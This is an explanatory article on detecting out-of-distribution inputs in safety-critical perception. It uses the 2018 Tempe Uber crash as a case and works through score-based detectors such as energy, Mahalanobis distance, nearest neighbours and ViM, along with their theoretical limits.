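# Detecting Unknown Inputs in Safety-Critical Perception: Methods, Evidence and the Limits of Guarantees

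## What is an unknown input, and why does it matter for perception?

A perception system turns sensor data, such as a camera image or a laser scan, into a description that other software or a person can act on, for example that an object is a cyclist or that an X-ray shows pneumonia. Most such systems learn from a finite set of labelled examples. In use they also receive inputs unlike any of those examples, and a classifier with a fixed list of classes will still give each one a label from the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a branch of machine learning that overlaps heavily with novelty detection, tries to flag such inputs before software or a person acts on the label. It matters most where a wrong label can injure someone, as in driving and medicine.

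### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. A developmental driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo XC90, at about 45 mph, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The fullest account of the last seconds is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

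The software sorted the objects it detected into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", the label for an unknown object. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. From then on the software kept changing her label but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
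| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

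The label mattered because the software used it to predict the object's path. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software gave each object a goal according to its class. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal, treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path. Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or about to travel along the neighbouring lane.

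At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in for fear that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

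This was a failure to handle an unexpected case, not a test of a novelty detector. The software had a class for pedestrians. A person crossing between junctions was also foreseeable, since Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. The software even had a label for unknown objects and applied it several times, but it assumed that an object with that label would stay where it was. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for people crossing midblock. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

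### From input to decision

A neural network classifier works in stages. The input *x*, say an image, is a long list of pixel values. Most of the network serves as a feature extractor, which converts that list into a shorter vector *z* of perhaps 1,024 numbers. These numbers are the features, and the vector as a whole is the network's representation of the input. The last layer then computes a raw score, or logit, for each class *k* as a weighted sum of the features:

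ℓₖ = Σⱼ wⱼₖ zⱼ

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(ℓₖ) / Σₘ exp(ℓₘ)

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier outputs the first class. The probabilities of the training classes always add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". A classifier trained only on vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles will therefore label a picture of a deer as one of those three.

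### Known and unknown inputs

An input is known, or in-distribution, if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and unknown, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from some other distribution. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write the training distribution as P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the label, and distinguish two kinds of shift from it. A semantic shift changes P(Y) by introducing new classes. A covariate shift changes the appearance of the inputs, P(X), while the set of labels stays the same, as when fog covers a familiar street or a hospital switches to a different scanner.

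Semantic and covariate shifts call for different responses. After a semantic shift, the correct class is not among the classifier's options, so the system should decline to choose. After a covariate shift, such as fog, a good classifier should still find the correct class, and flagging every foggy image would be a nuisance. Most research therefore focuses on semantic shift. However, Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk work such as medical image classification, designers may want the system to reject any input that deviates from the training data, whatever the reason.

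Whether an object counts as unknown depends on the classifier's list of classes as well as on the object itself. According to the NTSB, in one of the Uber fleet's earlier collisions a car hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that stuck out into its lane. The bollard is a familiar object in an odd shape if the classifier has a class for bollards, and a new kind of object if it doesn't.

Unknown inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the known ones. For a classifier of dog breeds, a breed missing from the training set is a near unknown and a lorry is a far unknown. Near unknowns are generally harder to detect, as Zhu, Ma and colleagues note in their review, *Open-world Machine Learning* (2024).

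Several research communities study versions of this problem under different names. The distinctions below follow the survey by Yang and colleagues, though many papers use the terms loosely.

| Name | What counts as known | What the method should flag | Must it also classify known inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | A single idea of "normal" | Any departure, in class or in appearance | No |
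| Novelty detection | One or more training classes | New classes, often as material for later learning | No |
| Open-set recognition | Several training classes | New classes | Yes |
| OOD detection | Usually several training classes | Mainly new classes | Usually |
| Outlier detection | The majority of a data set that is available in full | Members that differ markedly from the rest | No |

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same task, but researchers test them differently. Open-set researchers usually split one data set, for instance by training on six of the ten handwritten digits and holding back the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers usually take their unknowns from another data set, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Zhu and colleagues note that the unknowns in OOD tests therefore tend to differ more from the known classes.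 A method that does well on one kind of test may not do well on the other.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector assigns each input x a single number, the novelty score A(x), which is higher the less familiar the input looks. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system rejects the input if A(x) is above a threshold τ and otherwise lets the classifier make its prediction. Many papers, including the review by Zhu and colleagues, reverse the sign so that a high score means a familiar input, but the method is otherwise the same.

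When a system rejects an input during operation, it needs a safe way to respond. A runtime monitor is a component that watches a running system and triggers that response. For example, a car might slow down and pull over, or a diagnostic program might pass the image to a doctor. The right response can be hard to choose. In *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018), Dietterich gives the example of a car that detects an unidentified object on an icy day. The object turns out to be a blanket of snow, and braking hard for it may cause a collision.

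A detector can go wrong by flagging a known input, which is a false alarm, or by accepting an unknown one, which is a missed detection. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose that a detector gives these scores to ten inputs:

- Known: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70
- Unknown: 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
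| 0.45 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

No threshold classifies every input correctly, because the scores overlap. In the middle row, both error rates are 20%, which is the equal error rate.

Researchers mostly report two other figures. One is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen unknown input scores higher than a randomly chosen known one. The five unknown and five known inputs form 25 pairs. The unknown input at 0.35 outscores three of the known inputs, those at 0.50 and 0.60 outscore four each, and those at 0.80 and 0.90 outscore all five. The unknown input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

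FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. With only five known inputs, the detector must accept all five to reach 95%, as in the bottom row, so FPR95 is 60%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can mislead. The known inputs are by convention the positive class, so a false positive here is an unknown input that the detector failed to detect.

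One detector with an AUROC of 0.84 still accepts three in five unknown inputs when it is set to avoid rejecting known ones. Dietterich reports a similar trade-off from an experiment with printed letters. His group fitted a detector to the letters A and B and tested it on C to Z. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how rare unknown inputs are in operation, which largely determines what share of alarms are false.

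Low classification confidence is not a reliable sign of an unknown input, because confidence can be low for different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data itself. For example, a blurred photograph of an insect may fit two known species equally well, and more training pictures would not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty, which includes uncertainty about novel inputs, comes from what the model has not learned, and suitable training data would reduce it. Softmax probabilities do not distinguish the two, since a blurred insect and an unfamiliar one can both produce an even split, and an unfamiliar one can also produce a confident answer.

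### Possible, known and modelled universes

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, encountered the problem in a project on stream health. Biologists judge a stream's condition partly by the insects living in it. They net specimens and identify each one in the laboratory to at least genus level, which takes experts a long time. Dietterich's group set out to automate the identification. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (species or wider groups), which covered most of the stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies of the US Pacific Northwest. The group then trained a classifier that reached about 90% accuracy.

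A real net also brings up leaves, twigs, worms and other insects. According to Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, there are about 1,200 freshwater insect species in the United States and about 76,000 worldwide. The classifier had in effect divided the space of all possible images into 54 regions, so it labelled every twig and unfamiliar species as one of the 54 taxa. The group hoped that such items would fall near the boundaries between regions and receive low confidence, and Dietterich says this was sometimes true. But a rule that rejected low-confidence predictions still had an equal error rate of more than 20%.

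Both errors cause problems here. Lin, Larios and Lytle (2011), in *Fine-Grained Recognition for Arthropod Field Surveys*, note that a person must identify whatever the classifier rejects, so at that error rate an expert would have to identify at least one in five specimens of the trained taxa unnecessarily. At least one in five foreign objects would also be counted as a stonefly, caddisfly or mayfly, which would distort the assessment of the stream. Dietterich concluded that the classifier was unusable until someone solved the problem of new classes. The problem has persisted since that project. Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Insect*, cite an estimate that about 90% of the Earth's species are completely unknown, and observe that image classifiers for species are typically not designed to detect unseen ones.

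Dietterich distinguishes three nested universes. The possible universe contains everything that could occur and is presumably unbounded. The known universe is the part that the designers know about. The modelled universe is the part that the system can represent with its categories and features. In the insect project, the modelled universe included little more than the 54 taxa. The known universe also included the other catalogued species, as well as leaves and twigs. Species that nobody has described belong only to the possible universe.

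The Tempe crash is a similar case. A pedestrian crossing midblock was in Uber's known universe, since the company trained its operators for that situation, but its software could not assign that goal to a pedestrian. Designers can repair such a gap once they notice it, as Uber did, but they cannot cover the whole possible universe, because nobody can list its contents. This is what makes a setting an open world. Dietterich gives an old example from artificial intelligence, in which a list of many conditions for a car engine to start, such as fuel and a charged battery, still leaves out that there must be no potato in the tail pipe. He adds that even a complete list would be of limited use, because a model of everything would need an enormous amount of training data.

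A novelty detector is meant to work without the list. It only has to detect that the twig is none of the 54 taxa, not identify it. To do that, it needs a measurement that differs between twigs and stoneflies. The 2011 insect classifier relied largely on hand-designed image descriptors. A modern network learns its features from the training data, and according to Dietterich, supervised training yields only features sufficient to tell the known classes apart. Training does not reward the network for encoding what distinguishes a stonefly from objects outside the training set. If a stonefly and such an object end up with nearly the same feature vector, no threshold on a score computed from those features can separate them. Much of the research on detectors therefore concerns whether a learned representation can be trusted to separate the known classes from kinds of input absent from its training.

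## How do detectors turn a trained network into a novelty score?

Post-hoc detectors turn a trained classifier's features and logits into a novelty score without retraining the network, so engineers can add them to a classifier already in service. Engineers usually set the threshold using only known inputs, so that the detector accepts 95% of them. Because these scores are not fitted to unknown inputs, each relies on an assumption about the features or logits such inputs will produce.

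### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, compare it with a score that skips the softmax step and uses the largest logit directly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits and borrow the name "energy" from physics. The formulas for the three novelty scores are:

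- Maximum softmax probability: A(x) = −maxₖ pₖ
- Maximum logit: A(x) = −maxₖ ℓₖ
- Energy: A(x) = E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

Two inputs to a three-class classifier show how the scores can disagree.

| Logits | Top probability | Maximum-logit score | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | −5 | −5.07 |
| 3, 0, −1 | 0.936 | −3 | −3.07 |

Every logit in the bottom row is 2 lower than the one above it. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both rows give the same probabilities. The maximum-logit score and the energy both rise by 2, which marks the input in the bottom row as less familiar.

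The three quantities are linked by an identity that Liu and colleagues derive:

log maxₖ pₖ = E(x) + maxₖ ℓₖ

For the top row, adding the energy to the largest logit gives −5.07 + 5 = −0.07, the logarithm of the top probability, 0.936. Known inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels much of the difference between known and unknown inputs. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave a CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

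Energy and maximum logit nearly coincide when one logit dominates, but they differ when several logits are high. For example, an input with logits of 5, 5 and 5 has an energy of −6.10, so it counts as more familiar than an input with logits of 5, 2 and 1, even though its top probability is only 0.33. This can be an advantage, since an image that strongly resembles three known classes is ambiguous but not necessarily new.

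Liu and colleagues also argue that energy tracks the density of the known inputs. In an energy-based model, the density of x is proportional to exp(−E(x)), and they reason that training lowers the energy of the training images. But the training loss does not fix the level of the energy. For each image, the loss pushes the correct class's logit up in proportion to 1 minus its probability and every other logit down in proportion to its own probability, and these pushes sum to zero. Adding the same number to all the image's logits therefore changes its energy but not the loss.

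Experiments must therefore test whether known images have lower energy. On the CIFAR-10 network, replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the share of unknown images accepted from 51% to 33%, averaged over six collections. The gain was uneven, and the AUROC fell slightly for house numbers and photographs of textures.

Energy and maximum logit work only if the features of known inputs align more strongly with the weights of some class than the features of unknown inputs do. Neither formula measures how close an input is to the training data. Logits are weighted sums of the features, so doubling every feature turns logits of 5, 2 and 1 into 10, 4 and 2, and the energy drops to −10.00. An input with unusually large features can therefore score as more familiar than any training image.

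### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult raised this problem for softmax confidence in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015). Their evidence included "fooling" images, which other researchers had made to be meaningless to people but which networks classified with near certainty. They proposed OpenMax, an early method for deep networks that checks whether the whole pattern of logits is normal for the predicted class.

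OpenMax detects novelty from the pattern of logits across classes. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. An image made to fool the network may produce a high hammerhead logit without the rest of this pattern. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the correctly classified training images and measures each image's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used 20 per class). From this distribution it estimates how likely a new input is to be an outlier for each of the ten highest-scoring classes. It moves part of those classes' logits to an added "unknown" class and applies softmax to the enlarged list. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is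 too low.

OpenMax can detect an unknown object only if its logit pattern differs from that of the class it most resembles. An unfamiliar species of shark may not differ enough, and Bendale and Boult acknowledge that the system will probably accept unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones. They also recommend using a sample of unknown images to choose the settings, so the method partly depends on such examples.

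### Distance to the nearest class mean

Logits omit much of what the network computes. With 1,024 features and three classes, at least 1,021 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers altered images heavily but kept the change in the images' features mostly within such directions. The altered images no longer resembled any training image, yet the classifier remained confident.

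Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measure distance in feature space. Their method computes the mean feature vector μₖ of each class from the training images. It also computes one covariance matrix S, shared by all classes, which records how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. The novelty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

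A(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Multiplying by the inverse of S gives a deviation more weight in directions where the training features vary little. For example, if a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances, however, are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, because (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0, 2) is four.

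This score corresponds to a simple density model. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian with covariance S, the density at a point is proportional to exp(−d²/2), where d² is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The density at (2, 0) is about 1,800 times the density at (0, 2). Since all classes share the same S, the class with the nearest mean is also the one under which the input has the highest density.

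Lee and colleagues support the Gaussian assumption by noting that if the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. They suggest that the features of a softmax classifier may therefore be Gaussian too. But other feature distributions also lead to the softmax form, so the features need not be Gaussian. They also found that assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax output. This is good evidence that the means are well placed, but weaker evidence about the density far from them, where the detector's threshold has to be set.

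*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the feature vectors of each class are normally distributed, and a standard statistical test rejected normality for every class at the 5% level. With large samples, such a test rejects normality even when the departure from it is small, so the result does not by itself show that the Mahalanobis score fails. For Mahalanobis distance to work, each class should form one roughly elliptical cluster, the clusters should have similar shapes, and unknown inputs should fall outside all of them.

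Two additions contributed much of the original method's performance. The first slightly changes the pixels of each input to bring its features closer to the nearest class mean before measuring the distance. Lee and colleagues found that this separated known from unknown inputs more clearly. The second computes the distance at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum. When set to accept 95% of known images on a CIFAR-10 network, softmax confidence rejected 32% of house-number photographs, plain Mahalanobis distance 55%, and the version with both additions 96%.

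Using several layers does not work well on every network. Wang and colleagues tried it on a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The average AUROC was 0.56, close to chance and well below that of softmax confidence. They therefore used only the last feature layer.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes two recent variants of the Mahalanobis method. To improve detection of near unknowns, Relative Mahalanobis distance, by Ren and colleagues, compares the distance to each class with the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training data. Mahalanobis++, by Müller and Hein, rescales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance, which makes the features fit the Gaussian assumption better.

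Kim and Yoon's own method, MahaVar, extends Mahalanobis++ by also using the distances to the other classes. They observed that a known image usually lies close to one class mean and far from all the others, while the distances for an unknown image are more even. Suppose a known image has distances of 2, 30 and 30 to three class means, and an unknown one has 20, 30 and 30. The variances are about 174 and 22. MahaVar treats both a high variance and a small minimum distance as signs that an image is familiar.

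Their theoretical support comes from neural collapse, a pattern in which long training draws the features of each class towards the class mean and spaces the means equally far apart. This gives bounds on the variance for known inputs, provided that the means are equally spaced and every known input lies closer to its own class mean than half the distance between means. An unknown input that lands inside a class cluster would meet the same conditions, so the bounds do not help to detect it. Equal spacing of ImageNet's thousand class means also requires at least 999 feature dimensions. ViT-B, a common image network, has 768, so the assumption cannot hold exactly for it.

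### Distance to the nearest training images

Sun and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption and compare a new input with individual training images. Their method rescales all feature vectors to length 1 and stores those of the training images. For a new input it sorts the stored vectors by distance and takes the distance to the k-th nearest as the novelty score, where k now counts neighbours rather than classes:

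A(x) = rₖ(x) = ‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖

Here z* is the input's rescaled feature vector and z₍ₖ₎ is its k-th nearest stored vector. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, so the score is the radius of the smallest neighbourhood around the input that contains one in a thousand of the training images.

That radius gives a density estimate without any assumption about cluster shape. If k of n training points lie within distance rₖ, the local density is roughly k/n divided by the volume of that neighbourhood. Rescaled vectors with m features lie on the surface of a sphere, which has m − 1 dimensions, so the volume grows roughly as rₖ to the power m − 1. With three features, doubling the radius cuts the estimated density to about a quarter.

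The rescaling is essential because known images tend to have longer feature vectors than unknown ones, so two known images can be far apart in raw distance merely because their vectors are long. In an ImageNet experiment, rescaling reduced the share of unknown images accepted as known by 61 percentage points. However, it also removes information about length that the energy and maximum logit scores use, since longer vectors tend to produce larger logits.

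Sun and colleagues also prove that a threshold on rₖ makes the same decisions as the best possible classifier of known and unknown inputs, given the estimated density. The proof assumes that unknown inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere the density of known features is below a certain level, and that they never appear where it is higher. This excludes the most dangerous case, an unknown object whose features land in the middle of a dense known cluster. The theorem also takes the density estimate as given and does not establish how accurate it is with a realistic number of images.

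The nearest-neighbour score works only if known images have close neighbours in the training set and unknown images fall in sparse regions. Sun and colleagues found that it performed better with supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space, than with ordinary classifier training. The method must also store and search the training features, although a random 1% of the ImageNet features, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, gave similar results to the full set.

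### Combining features and logits

Logit scores don't capture some directions in feature space, and a distance computed without the class weights doesn't capture how strongly the input matches any particular class. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the two kinds of information.

Wang and colleagues find the directions in which the training features vary most. For a network with more than 1,500 features, they keep 1,000 of these directions, which form the principal subspace. The part of a new feature vector that lies outside this subspace is its residual, with length r(x). Training features usually have small residuals because the subspace is chosen to capture most of their variation, so a large residual suggests that the input combines features in a way the training images rarely did.

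ViM converts the residual into an extra logit for an imaginary "unknown" class by multiplying it by a constant α. The constant is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the others. After softmax, the probability of the imaginary class is the novelty score. Ranking inputs by that probability is equivalent to ranking them by

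A(x) = α r(x) − log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

which is the scaled residual plus the energy. Suppose that two inputs both have logits of 5, 2 and 1, but that their extra logits are 5 and 8. Their energies are the same, −5.07. Their combined scores are −0.07 and 2.93, which correspond to probabilities of 0.48 and 0.95 for the imaginary class. A value near one half is ordinary for a known input because of how α is defined, so the output is useful for ranking and is not the actual chance that an input is unknown.

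An experiment with a network trained on ImageNet shows why combining the residual with energy can help. For photographs of textures, the residual alone had an AUROC of 0.98 and energy alone had 0.81. For photographs of plant and animal species outside the training classes, energy did better, with 0.84 against 0.77 for the residual. ViM, which combines the two, reached 0.99 on the textures and 0.89 on the species. The species images had much smaller residuals than the textures, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why ViM gained less on them.

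ViM assumes that the features of known inputs lie close to a flat, lower-dimensional subspace of the feature space. To be detected, an unknown input must either fall far from that subspace or produce weak logits. ViM will accept an unknown input that lies close to the subspace and strongly matches a known class.

### Clipping and rescaling the features

Another group of methods changes the features before computing the logits and the energy. ReAct, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2021, caps every feature at a limit c:

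z̄ⱼ = min(zⱼ, c)

Unknown images often produce a few abnormally large features, which inflate the logits. Capping each feature is meant to limit this effect. Suppose a class logit is the sum of three features. A known image with features of 2, 2 and 2 has a logit of 6, and an unknown image with features of 0, 0 and 7 has a logit of 7. Capping each feature at 3 leaves the known image's logit at 6 and lowers the unknown image's to 3.

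The cap is set from the training features, for example at their 90th percentile. Capping helps only if unusually large features are more typical of unknown inputs, and this varies between networks. When Wang and colleagues applied ReAct to a RepVGG network, the average AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance, compared with 0.76 for energy without the cap.

Later methods also change the smaller features or the overall scale. According to Kim and Yoon, ASH sets features below a threshold to zero and enlarges the rest by a factor calculated from the input. Removing features can reduce the classifier's accuracy, and SCALE avoids this by enlarging the features without removing any. OptFS learns a scaling vector from the training data. AdaSCALE sets the threshold percentile for each input based on how the network responds to a small change in the pixels. Rescaling separates known inputs from unknown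 ones only if it strengthens the logits of the known inputs more.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, go back one step in the network. In many image networks, each feature is the average of a small grid of numbers, with one number for each part of the image, and averaging hides how those numbers are distributed. A grid containing 8, 0, 0 and 0 and a grid containing 2, 2, 2 and 2 both average 2, although their maximum values are 8 and 2. Catalyst takes a statistic fᵢ from each grid, such as its maximum, standard deviation or mean, caps it and adds up the results:

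γ(x) = Σᵢ min(fᵢ, c)

It then multiplies an existing score, such as energy, by γ. Since a more negative energy means a more familiar input, this widens the gap between known and unknown images if γ is larger for the known ones. For example, energies of −6 and −5.5 with γ values of 10 and 6 give scores of −60 and −33. Hassan and colleagues also tried adding γ to the score, which worked about as well at its best but was more sensitive to the settings.

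Catalyst can be added to energy, ReAct, SCALE or the nearest-neighbour score. It improved detection considerably when the unknown images were unlike the training classes, but the gain over SCALE was marginal when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. Hassan and colleagues attribute the marginal gain to the similarity of the learned features.

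## Why can a classifier's features miss an unknown object?

Classifier training rewards a network only for features that tell the known classes apart. A network that separates cars from trucks needs features that differ between the two, such as the height of the cab, but not features that distinguish dogs from both. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who give this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the network may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to match trucks on the features that separate them from cars.

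A classifier needs to keep very little information about an image to name its class. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, notes that naming one of K classes takes only about log₂ K bits. That is six bits for the 54 insect taxa and ten for the thousand classes of ImageNet, while a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits. Real networks keep far more than the minimum, but training on the known classes does not guarantee that the extra information includes what distinguishes an unknown object.

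### The overlap bound

Suppose a feature extractor φ maps an input x to features z = φ(x), and the novelty score A(x) = s(z) depends only on those features. Two inputs with the same features then get the same score, whatever s is. Exact matches are rare, but when the feature distributions of known and unknown inputs overlap, no choice of s can separate the two groups perfectly.

Let P be the distribution of the features of known inputs and Q the distribution of the features of unknown inputs. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one region B of feature space:

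TV(P, Q) = sup_B |Q(B) − P(B)|

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. A detector with threshold τ flags every input whose features lie in the region R where s(z) > τ. Its detection rate is Q(R) and its false-alarm rate is P(R), so

detection rate − false-alarm rate = Q(R) − P(R) ≤ TV(P, Q)

Suppose that feature space has only four regions.

| Region | Share of known inputs | Share of unknown inputs | Difference |
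|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the differences, or 0.3. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% can therefore detect at most 35% of the unknown inputs. Its AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is 0.755 here.

A better score can bring a detector closer to the bound but cannot raise the bound. Feature extraction can lower the bound but cannot raise it above its value for the raw images, because any region of feature space corresponds to a set of images. For example, photographs of cats and dogs hardly overlap as images, but their features can overlap almost completely. The same limit applies to detectors that also use earlier layers, such as the multi-layer Mahalanobis score, but with a longer vector in place of z, which may reduce the overlap. Because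 Q is unknown in an open world, researchers cannot compute the bound in advance. They can only estimate the overlap for unknown classes they choose themselves.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that the maximum logit detects unknown objects mainly because they lack familiar features, not because they contain new ones. Many learned features activate when a particular pattern is in the image and stay near zero otherwise. A known object activates many features that have positive weights for its class. An unknown object usually activates fewer such features, so its largest logit is lower, whatever else it contains.

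Their evidence starts with a 384-feature network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When they plotted the features of all ten classes in two dimensions, the six known classes formed separate clusters away from the centre. Most images of the four unknown classes lay in the middle, and Dietterich notes that the others overlapped known classes. Outlier detection assumes the opposite, that unknown inputs lie outside the training data. Plotting 384 features in two dimensions can distort distances, but a count of active features was consistent with the plot. On average, about ten features had an activation above 1 in images of known classes, compared with about six in images of unknown classes.

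The missing activity might have come from the background. Dietterich and Guyer checked this using PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined each object. They trained a network on eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, and held back seven, including cats, buses and sofas. They then blurred the object in each image, but not the background, and compared the features before and after. A feature that changes must depend at least partly on the object. The object's outline survives the blur, so a feature that stays the same may still respond to the object's shape.

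Blurring an object makes presence features less active and absence features more active. For example, an absence feature might respond to smooth surfaces, which a dog's fur lacks until it is blurred. Each kind can have a positive or negative weight for a given class, so there are four types of feature.

| Type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight for the class | Effect of blurring on the logit |
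|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Lowers it |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Lowers it |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Raises it |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Raises it |

If the hypothesis is right, an unknown object should affect the logit much as blurring a known one does. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on 857 images of the unknown classes by comparing each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution in known images. In the image with the highest novelty score, positive presence features lowered the logit by 6.23 and negative absence features by 1.11. The other two types together lowered it by only 0.18. Across all the images, positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the unknown images with the lowest novelty scores, these features contributed more than they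 did in the average known image.

The logit could also have fallen because an unknown object strongly activated features that count against the class, which would be a sign of something foreign. Part of the 1.11 may have come from this, although Dietterich and Guyer count it as lost familiarity. The experiment supports their account of where the signal comes from, but the signal was weak, with the maximum logit reaching an AUROC of only 0.67 on these images.

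They also tested three predictions, one of which was that the maximum logit would beat Mahalanobis distance, which weights every feature whether or not it matters to the class. The maximum logit did better in all five comparisons.

| Data set | Known and unknown classes | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
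| ImageNette, a small part of ImageNet | 6 and 4 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, easier unknowns | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| ImageNet, harder unknowns | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

This is a loose test, since non-Gaussian features could also make Mahalanobis distance perform badly. The unknown classes here also resemble the known ones more closely than do the house numbers on which Lee and colleagues reported good results.

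The second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look new. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. The third prediction was that training on extra classes would improve detection, because a network needs more varied features to separate more classes. On CIFAR-100, training on 80 further classes raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.76 to 0.89. Images of unknown classes still activated fewer features than images of known ones, and Mahalanobis distance still reached an AUROC of only 0.59.

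If the hypothesis holds, an object with all the features of a familiar class and an extra one should pass as familiar. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings. The head, legs and trunk produce a high elephant logit, and the wings don't reduce it. A photograph of an unknown object beside a familiar one poses the same problem, because the familiar object alone keeps the largest logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately, which helps only if the first step finds the unknown one.

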